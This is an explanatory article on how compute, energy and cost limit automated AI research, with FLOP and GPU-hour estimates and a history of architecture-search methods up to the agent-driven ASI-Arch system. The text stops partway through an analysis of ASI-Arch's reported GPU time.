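# How computing power, energy and cost limit automated AI research

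## What does automated AI research use computing power for?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to propose, run and analyse experiments meant to improve AI systems. An AI system may suggest a new layout for a neural network, write training text for another model, or adjust the settings of a training run. It may then test the change and decide what to try next. People did nearly all of this work until a few years ago, but that has changed quickly at the large AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the company Anthropic, where AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

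Automated AI research takes computing power, or compute, and most of it runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once. Researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a change to a neural network will help, so a person or program has to train a network with the change and measure the result. AI research therefore has running costs that research in pure mathematics, for example, does not.

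### The research cycle

AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, runs the simplest form of the cycle. It uses an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, writing and running code as it goes. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the agent edits the script that trains a model, runs the script for about five minutes on a GPU, and checks the validation loss, which measures the model's error on text outside its training data. The agent keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and otherwise restores the old script, then starts again. At five minutes a round, one GPU can run at most 288 experiments a day, which costs about $48 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

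The time limit restricts how much computing time a bad idea can use, and the single score makes it fairly clear whether an edit helped. Larger versions work the same way. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved all three of the public training recipes they started with (the code and settings that govern a training run), with no human help during the search. The agents did not score their own work, and the record included crashed runs as well as successful ones so that later proposals could take account of both. The agent in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) typically goes through 50 to 200 rounds and keeps a file with the name, basic idea and scores of every model it has tried.

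OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's agents into six phases, following a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026 the agents did more work in every phase, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI made these measurements itself and calls them preliminary. They suggest that agents now do much of the building and running, while people still choose the direction of the research.

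### Four uses of computing power

Automated AI research uses computing power for four things. The first is experiments, each of which trains or tests a model that nobody will release. The second is producing training data, which models now often write or rewrite for other models (synthetic data). The third is the final training run, which produces the released model after experiments have settled its design. The fourth is running the AI researchers, which are themselves large models and occupy GPUs whenever they read, reason or write code.

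Few developers publish enough data to compare these uses. Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured its development in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour). Final training runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Experiments, failed runs and other development took 6.85 million, or 82% of the two combined. Generating synthetic data took 4.87 million GPU-hours on AMD chips, which run at a different speed and draw about a third as much power, so this figure can't be added directly to the other two.

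Development's share of computing power varied by stage. It was lowest, at 68.5%, in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, because the final pretraining runs are so big. In the next stage, where the team tried many mixtures of data, it was 97.5%.

Compute use for Moshi, a speech model, followed much the same pattern. Leaving aside work on language models, architecture design and tuning took 71% of the compute and the final models less than 4%, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026). Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Validation and evaluation together took 10%, equivalent to over 35 years of work for a single GPU. Commercial developers seem to follow a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs made up less than a quarter of research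 and development compute spending at the three companies it examined.

Morrison and colleagues' accounts of the Olmo project have no entry for AI systems doing research, because people ran the project. Similar accounts for OpenAI would need one. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th-percentile user more than $7,000. The agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a new model, reported that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, which may still be small.

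In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, compute for training, and data as separate inputs to AI progress, because a shortage of any one of them might hold back the rest. They found no data on what companies spend on running AI researchers, and nobody outside the companies can currently fill this gap.

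### Counting operations

Comparing such different uses requires a common unit. The usual one is the FLOP, an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. For language models, a simple rule gives a fair approximation of the number of FLOP from the number of parameters (the numbers inside the network that training sets) and the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes).

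To process a token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming signal and adds the product to a running sum. Reading a prompt or generating text requires only these two operations per parameter, so each token read or written takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

Training has to do more. After the token has passed forward through the network, the training program works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and for this it goes back through the layers from last to first. At every layer it makes two calculations. It finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which tells it how to adjust them, and it finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs in order to continue with the layer below. Each calculation again takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The way back therefore costs 4 FLOP, the way forward costs 2, and training costs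 6 in all:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

generation FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens read or written

The rule leaves out attention, the operation by which each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, so the rule's estimate is too low for very long documents. For ordinary training runs, the error is small compared with the other uncertainties described below.

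For mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent models, the formula should count only the active parameters, those that a single token uses. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative sub-networks, the "experts", and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. A model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, takes about 60 billion FLOP per training token, as much as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. It still needs enough memory to hold all 100 billion.

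### From operations to GPU-hours, dollars and kilowatt-hours

A chip's maker states its peak speed in FLOP per second. For the H100, at the numerical precision common in training, this is 9.89 × 10¹⁴. No real job reaches the peak, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a job does achieve is its utilisation. The conversion, which Denain and Wu use in the same form for dollars, is then:

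GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

dollars = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

kilowatt-hours = GPU-hours × kilowatts per GPU, with its share of server and cooling

The figures below are for training a small language model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. The figures assume that it costs $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts.

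| | One model | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| H100 time | 84 GPU-hours | 84,000 GPU-hours |
| Cost | $170 | $170,000 |
| Electricity | 120 kWh | 120,000 kWh |

The utilisation assumed in the table is somewhat generous. In *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing the mixture of training data, training a model of the same size on 32 billion tokens took 233 GPU-hours. At that rate, 20 billion tokens would have taken about 146 GPU-hours, compared with 84 in the table. The team used Nvidia GH200s, whose graphics processor has about the same peak speed as the H100, so utilisation was roughly 23%. They ran standard code without special tuning, as researchers trying out an idea usually would.

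Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's arithmetic capacity. They assume a lower share for reinforcement learning (5 to 20% in their main text, 1 to 10% in the appendix), in which a model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks. The share is lower because a chip that generates text one token at a time has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token, and its arithmetic units sit idle while it does so.

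Denain and Wu use a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for spending in 2024 and 2025, which would put the single run in the table at about $125 to $255. The electricity figure is more reliable. Morrison and colleagues multiply the GPU's own power draw by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment, and again by 1.2 for cooling and other losses in the building. For the pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 model, this gives 1,423 megawatt-hours over about 1.05 million GPU-hours, or about 1.36 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour. Other developers count less of the electricity used. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, assumes 560 watts for each GH200 module and adds nothing for the building, so its energy total would be lower than Olmo 3's even for identical work.

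### Why a thousand candidates are expensive

A student could afford $170 for one experiment, but a search for a better design may need to compare hundreds or thousands of candidates. Training a thousand such models would take 84,000 GPU-hours (right-hand column of the table), or more than nine years on a single H100. That is about a third of the GPU-hours the Allen Institute used for the final training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model.

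Training cost rises faster than model size, because developers usually train larger models on more text. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens costs a hundred times as much to train. Training a thousand candidates with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each would take 8.4 million GPU-hours and cost about $17 million. That is slightly more GPU time than the Olmo 3 team used on its H100s for all its experiments and final runs combined.

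Researchers therefore try to learn what they can from much smaller models. *LinMix* trained 1,024 models of 100 million parameters each in about 1,800 GPU-hours, less computing time than eight of its billion-parameter runs. Such proxy experiments help only to the extent that results from small models predict how large ones will behave.

An AI researcher can use much less computing power than the experiment it plans. Chan and colleagues assume that an AI agent outputs 500,000 tokens on a task that would fill one human working day. For a model with 100 billion active parameters (a round number, since the leading companies do not publish theirs), the 2-FLOP rule gives 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the training run in the table. This is a lower bound, because agents also have to read code, logs and their own earlier notes. OpenAI's figure of $600 a day for the median researcher would pay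 for three or four of those training runs, though it is based on customer prices and so is probably above the company's own cost. A laboratory that runs many agents and small experiments could therefore spend as much on the agents as on the experiments, while one that tests its ideas on large models would spend far more on the experiments.

These calculations point to four limits: money, the supply of chips, electricity, and the need to run experiments at all. Which limit matters most depends on the organization. A university group runs out of money long before it strains the power grid, whereas a company with billions to spend may be unable to get enough chips or connect them to the grid. Some evidence suggests that GPUs are scarce even at OpenAI, which calls compute a "gating factor" for progress. In August 2026, new security rules forced its researchers to cut back work on Astra, then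 its newest model, and the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the researchers apparently had other work waiting to run.

How much the other limits matter depends on how many experiments AI researchers need to run and how large those experiments must be. If a few small tests teach them enough, they can make a lot of progress with a fixed stock of chips. But if every promising idea needs a trial near full size, more and better AI researchers will mostly wait for GPUs. That would make self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in chips or human researchers, much less likely.

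## Why does searching for architectures take so much GPU time?

Architecture search automatically looks for a good layout for a neural network: the number of layers, the operation each layer performs and the connections between them. Researchers automated this part of AI research years before language models could write usable code, and their papers usually report how much computing a search took. One search in 2016 took something like half a million GPU-hours, while another in 2018 took ten GPU-hours. Most of the reduction came from judging each candidate on less evidence, and nearly all of it was for small image classifiers.

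### The parts of a search

Every search has a search space, a search strategy and a method of evaluation. The search space is the set of layouts the search can reach. The strategy picks which to try next, and evaluation scores each one, normally by its accuracy on data held back from training.

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes the search that made the field popular. The search looked for a network to classify CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. The candidates were convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters across the image. For each layer, the search could choose among four filter heights, four widths and four numbers of filters, which makes 64 combinations. A 15-layer network can therefore take 64¹⁵ forms, or about 10²⁷, without counting the possible connections between layers.

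The strategy was a small neural network, the controller, which wrote out a layout one choice at a time. A program then built that network, trained it for 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and measured its accuracy on 5,000 other images. The cube of the accuracy was the reward, R, and the controller changed according to this rule:

change in the controller's parameters ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P(layout)

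Here P(layout) is the probability that the controller assigned to the layout, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. The rule makes a network's features more likely in later candidates if the network does better than that average, and less likely if it does worse.

The controller itself cost next to nothing to run. It had two layers of 35 units, or roughly 20,000 parameters, while the networks it designed had millions. But it could not improve without rewards, and each reward required a training run. The cost of the search is therefore close to:

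search GPU-hours ≈ number of candidates × GPU-hours to train one candidate

A better search strategy or a smaller search space reduces the number of candidates to evaluate. The only other way to save GPU time is to use less of it on each candidate, which usually makes the candidate's score less reliable.

### What the early searches cost

Zoph and Le's controller tried 12,800 layouts, with 800 training at a time on 800 GPUs. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that this took 28 days, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks. The 2017 paper lists the total as 22,400 GPU-hours, but 800 GPUs running for 28 days is 22,400 GPU-days. The 2,000 GPU-hours it lists for its own search, which produced a network named NASNet, should also be GPU-days.

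| Search | GPUs | Days | GPU-days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, longer estimate | 800 | 28 | 22,400 | 537,600 |
| Zoph and Le, shorter estimate | 800 | 14 | 11,200 | 268,800 |
| NASNet | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 48,000 |

Zoph and Le's search used an average of 42 GPU-hours for each of its 12,800 candidate networks on the longer estimate, or 21 on the shorter. Some of that may have been waiting time, because the controller collected results in groups of eight, and a GPU that finished early could have sat idle until the slowest network in its group was done.

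All this computation produced a network that roughly matched the best human design. The search's own best network misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Researchers then widened every layer by 40 filters, which cut the error to 3.65%. A similar network designed by people had an error of 3.74%, and a variant of that network reached 3.46% with a technique the search did not allow.

The NASNet search took less GPU time than its predecessor mainly because it looked for two small building blocks, or cells, rather than a whole network. One cell preserves the size of the image and the other halves it. People decided how to stack copies of them. The search ran on CIFAR-10, and the team then stacked more copies of the same cells to classify ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs. The resulting network reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.2 percentage points above the best published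 human design. The search took about an eleventh of the GPU-days of its predecessor, but it ran on faster chips. Zoph and colleagues estimated that the procedure itself was about seven times as efficient. Published figures for GPU time vary even for this well-known search: *SNAS* (2018), a paper on a competing method, lists it at 1,800 GPU-days.

Switching to an evolutionary strategy did not change the scale of GPU time needed. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept a population of networks, made altered copies of the good ones, and favoured younger networks over older ones so that a network with one lucky score could not stay in the population forever. On the same hardware, evolution found good networks sooner than reinforcement learning (the reward-based method of Zoph and Le), especially early in the search. The resulting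 network, AmoebaNet, set a new ImageNet record of 83.9%. But the search still had to train its candidates, and *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (Gu, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) reports that such evolutionary searches take thousands of GPU-days.

### Stopping weak candidates early

The most obvious way to save GPU time is to train each candidate for less time. Zoph and Le stopped at 50 epochs, and Zoph and colleagues compared candidates after 20. Successive halving trains candidates for longer only if they do well after a short training run. A search might begin by training 64 networks for one epoch each. It then drops the worse half and trains the remaining 32 to a total of two epochs, then trains the best 16 of those to a total of four, and continues until one network remains and has trained for 64 epochs.

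Training all 64 networks for 64 epochs each would take 4,096 epochs in total. The halving schedule takes 64 epochs for the first round and 32 for each of the six later rounds, because the number of networks halves each time the extra training per network doubles. The total is 256 epochs, one-sixteenth as many.

The method fails when the ranking of the candidates changes during training. Large networks often improve slowly at first, as do networks with a low learning rate, the setting that determines how far each training step moves the parameters. A design that would have won after 64 epochs may be in the bottom half after one and be discarded. Giving each network more epochs in the first round reduces this risk, but that round has the most networks, so the compute saved shrinks quickly.

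### Sharing weights

ENAS, which Pham and colleagues published in 2018, avoids training each candidate separately. It builds one large network, a supernet, that contains every candidate as a sub-network. The controller picks a candidate, and the program briefly trains that part of the supernet. The next candidate inherits the trained weights wherever the two overlap. The program can then score any candidate immediately with its inherited weights, and it trains only the winner from scratch.

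ENAS took about ten hours on one GPU, according to the survey *AutoML* (2019), which calls this nearly 1,000 times faster than Zoph and Le's search. But the survey also reports that their search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, which makes the ratio of GPU time nearly 54,000. The ratio would be 4,800 even against NASNet.

The two searches behind these ratios measure different things. Zoph and Le measured how well each network did with its own weights, while ENAS measures how well it does with weights that are also trained as part of many other networks. A candidate in ENAS may score well simply because the search happened to train its parts more often, so picking the top-ranked candidate can mean missing a better one.

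Training the supernet more evenly improves the ranking but reduces the GPU time saved. *LLM-NAS* (Zhu, Zhang and Huang, 2025) reports that FairNAS, which trains every part of the supernet equally, needs about 10 GPU-days (240 GPU-hours) on Nvidia's V100 chip to prepare a supernet for ImageNet. That is still far less than the early searches used, and once the supernet is trained, scoring another candidate takes almost no GPU time.

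### Searching by gradient

DARTS, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang introduced in 2018, does without a controller. A designer normally has to choose one operation for each connection in the network. It might be a convolution, a pooling step (which summarises each small patch of the image by its largest or average value) or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. DARTS runs all of them and mixes the results:

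output = p₁ × operation₁(input) + p₂ × operation₂(input) + ...

The shares p add up to 1 and depend on a set of adjustable numbers, α. Since the output changes smoothly with α, the program can compute which way to move α to reduce the error, just as it does for the network's ordinary weights, w. The layout thus becomes one more thing to train. This creates an optimisation problem on two levels:

outer level: choose α to minimise the validation loss at w*(α)

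inner level: w*(α) = the weights that minimise the training loss for that α

Solving the inner problem properly would require retraining the whole network from scratch after every change to α, which would bring back the original demand for GPU time. DARTS instead alternates between one step on the weights, using the training data, and one step on α, using the validation data. It treats the partly trained weights as though they were w*(α). When the search ends, it keeps the operation with the largest share at each connection, deletes the others and trains the remaining network from scratch. Zhu and colleagues put the GPU time at 4 GPU-days, or 96 GPU-hours.

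The approximation has a well-known failure. A skip connection has no weights to train, so it is useful from the first step, while the convolutions beside it are still producing noise. The updates to α therefore tend to favour skip connections, which can take over most of the network in a long search. The mixture may still work, because the convolutions contribute a little, but after the program deletes them, the final network has too few trainable layers to do the task. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on a benchmark of small networks, the layout from DARTS reached only 68.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while FairNAS found layouts that reached 92 to 93%. Such a collapse would explain the gap.

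### Searching on the real task

DARTS also uses a lot of memory because it runs every operation at every connection and stores the results. Researchers therefore ran the search on small images with a shallow network, then transferred the result to the larger task. Cai, Zhu and Han's ProxylessNAS (2018) activates only a sampled path through the supernet at each step, so it needs about as much memory as a single ordinary network and can search on ImageNet directly.

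ProxylessNAS searched directly on ImageNet in 200 GPU-hours. NASNet's search took 48,000 GPU-hours (the 2,000 GPU-days in the table above), 240 times as many, even though it used only the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. Other direct searches took about as much GPU time as ProxylessNAS. The one in *Scalable NAS with Factorizable Architectural Parameters* (2019) ran for 19 hours on eight V100s, or 152 GPU-hours.

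Direct search avoids the risk that a layout suits small pictures and not large ones, but the candidates still share weights, so the ranking problem remains. Trying one path at a time also gives a noisier estimate of which way to move α than running every operation would. The search figures leave out the final training of the winner, which in *Scalable NAS* took another 250 epochs on the same eight GPUs when the team transferred a layout to ImageNet. When the search takes so little GPU time, final training is no longer a small addition to the total.

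### Scoring networks without training them

Some methods do no training during the search. They create a candidate with random weights, pass a small batch of data through it and compute a score from the result. One score measures how differently the untrained network responds to different images, on the theory that a network that responds to two images in the same way at the start will be hard to train to distinguish them. Other scores measure how strongly the output depends on each weight. Computing a score takes seconds at most, so each candidate uses almost no GPU time.

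Researchers usually test these scores with the Spearman rank correlation, which compares a score's ranking of designs with their ranking after full training. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Gu and colleagues note that the strongest published scores reach 0.5 to 0.82 on standard benchmarks. Squaring 0.82 gives 0.67, so even the best score leaves about a third of the variation in rank unexplained. That is accurate enough to discard very weak designs, but much less useful for choosing between the last few good ones, which is where the improvement from an architecture search comes from.

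Zhu and colleagues combined 13 scores in a statistical model that predicts accuracy, which raised the rank correlation to about 0.90. With this predictor and a language model that proposed the layouts, a search took three minutes. When they used a single score instead of the 13, the search covered less of the best available trade-off between accuracy and speed (0.82, compared with 0.98 for the full method).

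The three-minute figure excludes a great deal of earlier work. Zhu and colleagues searched a benchmark of 15,625 small networks whose accuracy and running speed other researchers had already measured, and they first had to train their predictor on a sample of such networks. Anyone who moves to a new kind of network has no such measurements and must either train enough of those networks to build a predictor or trust the raw scores.

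### Random search as a rival

If scores are imprecise, a sophisticated strategy may gain little over picking candidates at random. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested this and found random search competitive with specialised methods, including ENAS. Many earlier papers had compared their final network with published networks that differed in search space and training settings as well as in strategy, so readers couldn't tell from these comparisons whether the strategy had helped.

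The early searches did include random baselines, and the learned strategies beat them. On a language task, Zoph and Le's controller found a better best network than random search did, and its top networks were also better on average. In the NASNet search space, the best network found by reinforcement learning was over 1 percentage point more accurate than the best found by random search with the same computing resources. But the gap was smaller than in the earlier work, and Zoph and colleagues called random search "a difficult baseline to beat". They thought this was because their search space was well constructed. A random cell is usually decent when people have already restricted the choice to sensible ones.

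So NASNet's success came partly from the human knowledge built into its search space, and that knowledge used no GPU time. This lends some support to the view that better researchers can make up for scarce computing power, although the researchers in these cases were people. Searches guided by language models now test that view more directly.

### Cheap search in 2025 and 2026

Gu and colleagues ran one of the searches that used the least GPU time, on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. One copy of a small language model wrote the code for a network. The search program trained the network for one epoch, and another copy of the model used the result and the last five attempts to suggest a change. A search of 2,000 steps took about 18 GPU-hours, or 32 seconds a step. Zoph and Le may have spent 42 GPU-hours on each candidate, which would be over 4,000 times as much. Training for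 one epoch instead of 50 accounts for a factor of 50. The rest comes from a faster chip, smaller networks and the many candidates that failed before they used much time.

During the searches, the best one-epoch accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 28.2% to 69.2% with DeepSeek-Coder, a language model of 6.7 billion parameters, and from 50.0% to 71.5% with Qwen2.5, a model of similar size. However, only 376 of the 2,000 Qwen2.5 programs ran successfully. On a set of larger images, DeepSeek-Coder produced 13 working networks in 2,000 attempts.

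It is less clear how good the resulting designs are, because Gu and colleagues left training the best ones to the end for future work. A search that selects for accuracy after one epoch will find networks that learn quickly in that epoch, but these may not be the ones that end up best. The 18 GPU-hours cover generating and roughly sorting 2,000 ideas, so a fair comparison with the older searches would have to add the GPU time needed to check the leading ones.

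AgentNAS did check them. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, designed it to separate the contribution of a language model from that of conventional search. It works in three phases:

1. A language model proposes networks and training settings, sees how they score after 30% of their planned training, and tries again, up to 160 times. The program trains the eight best in full and keeps the winner.
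2. The language model divides the winner into parts and writes several alternatives for each, which creates a search space for that task.
3. An evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of the parts, and the program again trains the eight best in full.

Jeong and colleagues ran AgentNAS on 17 tasks, including photographs, heart recordings, satellite data and chess positions. It beat the published results they compared it with on 11 of them. Each task took between 9 and 698 GPU-hours on RTX 2080 Ti cards, an older gaming model, and all 17 took about 4,600. The total cost was $988, including $220 for the language model. Each of the roughly 4,500 candidates therefore took about one GPU-hour and cost about 22 cents on average. The cost was low partly because these cards rent for about 8 cents an hour.

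AgentNAS still used much more GPU time than weight sharing. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories, it took 285 GPU-hours, while a descendant of DARTS had taken 9.5 on a faster chip. AgentNAS had a lower error, 15.5% compared with 24.0%, but it also chose its own training settings, so not all of the improvement came from the layout. When Jeong and colleagues retrained AgentNAS's networks with the settings of einspace, an evolutionary search without a language model, the networks still beat einspace's on four of six tasks.

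The language model's knowledge replaced some experiments. On a task with tiled photographs, einspace tried 500 networks from a standard starting point and reached an error of 39.4%. The language model tried 160 and reached 11.2%. But its knowledge came mostly from the published literature. For a problem in fluid flow, all three language models that Jeong and colleagues tried proposed the same type of network, which researchers had already developed for equations like those for fluid flow. Language models may help less on tasks for which nobody has yet found a good design.

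Language models also stopped producing good ideas fairly soon, and conventional search sometimes found further improvements. Over ten repetitions on six tasks, following the language model with evolutionary search gave a statistically significant improvement on three. Random search did about as well as evolution, with each doing better on three tasks, which is consistent with Li and Talwalkar's result. A gradient-based method did far worse on two tasks, with an error of 75.6% on the tiled photographs compared with 8.5% for evolution, though nobody had tuned it for this use.

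Partial training sometimes misled the search. On Language, a task similar to language identification, the first phase cut the error after partial training from 10.0% to 6.0%, but the first network it proposed did better on the final test than the one it selected. The one-hour limit on each trial may also have favoured small networks. More than a third of the successful trials used nearly all of the hour.

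### Why this does not make search cheap for language models

The tasks in these studies are small. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, and Jeong and colleagues note that they tested no large-scale or generative tasks. Zoph and Le also searched for a language-model component in 2016, testing at most 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible candidates. But their largest final model had 54 million parameters, about 5% as many as the one-billion-parameter model used above as an example of a cheap experiment.

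The table multiplies the number of candidates in three of the searches by the 84 GPU-hours that model took, and by 8,400 GPU-hours for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The costs assume $2 per GPU-hour.

| Candidates | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 320 (AgentNAS, one task) | 27,000 GPU-hours, $54,000 | 2.7 million GPU-hours, $5.4 million |
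| 2,000 (Gu and colleagues) | 168,000 GPU-hours, $340,000 | 17 million GPU-hours, $34 million |
| 12,800 (Zoph and Le) | 1.1 million GPU-hours, $2.2 million | 108 million GPU-hours, $215 million |

The shortcuts could lower these figures, but each is harder to use with models this large. One epoch on CIFAR-10 takes seconds and is a fiftieth of the training Zoph and Le used. Developers typically train a large language model on most of its text only once or a few times, so one epoch may be nearly the whole run, and stopping early means judging the model after it has trained on only a fraction of its text. A supernet must hold the alternatives for every layer in memory, which is hard when a single version already fills several GPUs. A predictor like that of Zhu and colleagues needs examples of architectures that have already been trained. Producing a table of 15,625 language models with a billion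 parameters each would take 1.3 million H100-hours, nearly as much as all the final training runs of Olmo 3.

Language-model developers therefore use small proxy experiments. ASI-Arch, a system of AI agents that searches for new language-model architectures, does most of its testing on models far smaller than those people use. This brings the compute needed to test each candidate back down to a few GPU-hours.

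## What does architecture research by AI agents cost?

ASI-Arch's agents write the code for each new network. A classic architecture search can only combine operations from a fixed set, but an agent can write any layer that it can express as a program. Agents can also write code that crashes, runs very slowly or scores well only because of a bug, so the search spends some GPU time on mistakes that a fixed set of operations would have ruled out.

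In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that the AI system ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and found 106 "state-of-the-art" designs in about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour. They claim that architectural discoveries grow in proportion to computing power, so human effort no longer limits research. If they are right, money and chips could largely determine how fast AI research advances.

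### How ASI-Arch works

The system looks for better forms of linear attention. Linear attention condenses earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, so the work per token stays constant instead of growing with the length of the text, as in ordinary attention. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers. The agents could rewrite its central layer, but they had to keep the layer's inputs, outputs and main dimensions and avoid operations whose computation grows with the square of the text length.

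For each experiment, the Researcher module randomly picks one of the ten best designs so far and reads descriptions of four of the next forty. It then writes the code for a change and a rationale. Before any training, a language model compares the rationale with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects the design if the idea is not new. Another check rejects code that would be too slow on long texts or that lets the network see the later tokens it has to predict. A rejected design goes back for a rewrite. These checks take a few calls to a language model and can save hours of GPU time.

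The Engineer module trains and tests the network. If a run crashes, the module reads the error log, repairs the code and tries again until training succeeds. It also stops runs that take two or three times as long as usual or whose loss is suspiciously low. In Gu and colleagues' search with Qwen2.5, about four-fifths of the programs failed, so repairs probably keep many ideas from being discarded, though each failed attempt may use some GPU time. The Analyst module then compares the result with those of closely related designs and looks for remedies in a library of findings from nearly 100 papers.

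The system ranks its designs by this formula:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge's score]

Both improvements are relative to DeltaNet. The function σ is the sigmoid, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that is steep near zero and flattens out for large values, so no single measurement can dominate the total. ASI-Arch discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network has access to the correct answers. The judge is another language model, which grades novelty, complexity, efficiency and performance on a scale that gives DeltaNet 5 points and Gated DeltaNet, an improved version designed by humans, 10.

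Liu and colleagues added the judge because a search that optimises only measured scores may raise them without producing a better network. But a third of the fitness score then depends on a language model's rating, so a design that looks original can outrank one that works slightly better.

### From 1,773 candidates to five

The search had three stages:

| Stage | Designs | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours |
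|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion | about 10,000 |
| Larger models | about 400 | 340 million | 1 billion | about 10,000 |
| Final comparison | 5 | 340 million | 15 billion | no separate figure |

In the first stage, 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. The team dropped those that were too complex or had too many parameters and trained about 400 of the rest at the larger size. The 106 that Liu and colleagues call state of the art had a lower training loss than Gated DeltaNet and a higher average score on seven tests. Some of the margins were small. AdaptiveEntropyGateNet gained 0.27 percentage points, while OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter gained 2.48.

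Only five designs went on to the longer training run. The best of them, PathGateFusionNet, averaged 48.51% on eight tests, compared with 46.54% for DeltaNet, 47.32% for Gated DeltaNet and 47.84% for Mamba2, another efficient design by human researchers. Mamba2 had already beaten DeltaNet by 1.30 points, about two-thirds of PathGateFusionNet's 1.97-point lead. More than half of that 1.97-point lead came from one yes-or-no test, BoolQ, on which DeltaNet did unusually badly. The tests had also guided the search, so they are a weak check on whether the designs are better in general.

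Liu and colleagues trained each network on the same number of tokens, however long that took. They did not write optimised GPU code for the new designs or compare their speed. A network that learns slightly more per token but trains much more slowly would be a poor choice for a developer who is short of GPUs.

Some of the designs may also have performed better because they were larger than DeltaNet, which had 340 million parameters in the larger configuration. Liu and colleagues report that most designs had 400 to 600 million parameters. This must refer to the same configuration, since the exploration models had about 20 million. The team removed the largest designs before the second stage, but any remaining design with more than 340 million parameters had an advantage over DeltaNet from its size alone.

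### Five minutes of arithmetic, 5.6 hours of GPU time

Each exploration run should have taken an H100 about five minutes at 40% utilisation, because training a model with 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 20 million × 1 billion, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. But the 1,773 experiments used 10,000 GPU-hours, an average of 5.6 GPU-hours each, which is 67 times that estimate.

An older chip could explain only a small part of this gap. The paper's appendix lists the training software and numerical precision but not the GPU. Nvidia's A100 preceded the H100 and has about a third of its peak speed. It would take 16 minutes, a twentieth of the reported time.

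Low utilisation probably explains more. The layers of these models are only 256 numbers wide, so each operation is too small to keep a large GPU busy, and newly written code usually runs much slower than code that specialists have tuned for the chip. But if training took all 5.6 hours, an H100 would have run at 0.6% of its peak speed, which seems too low even for poor code.

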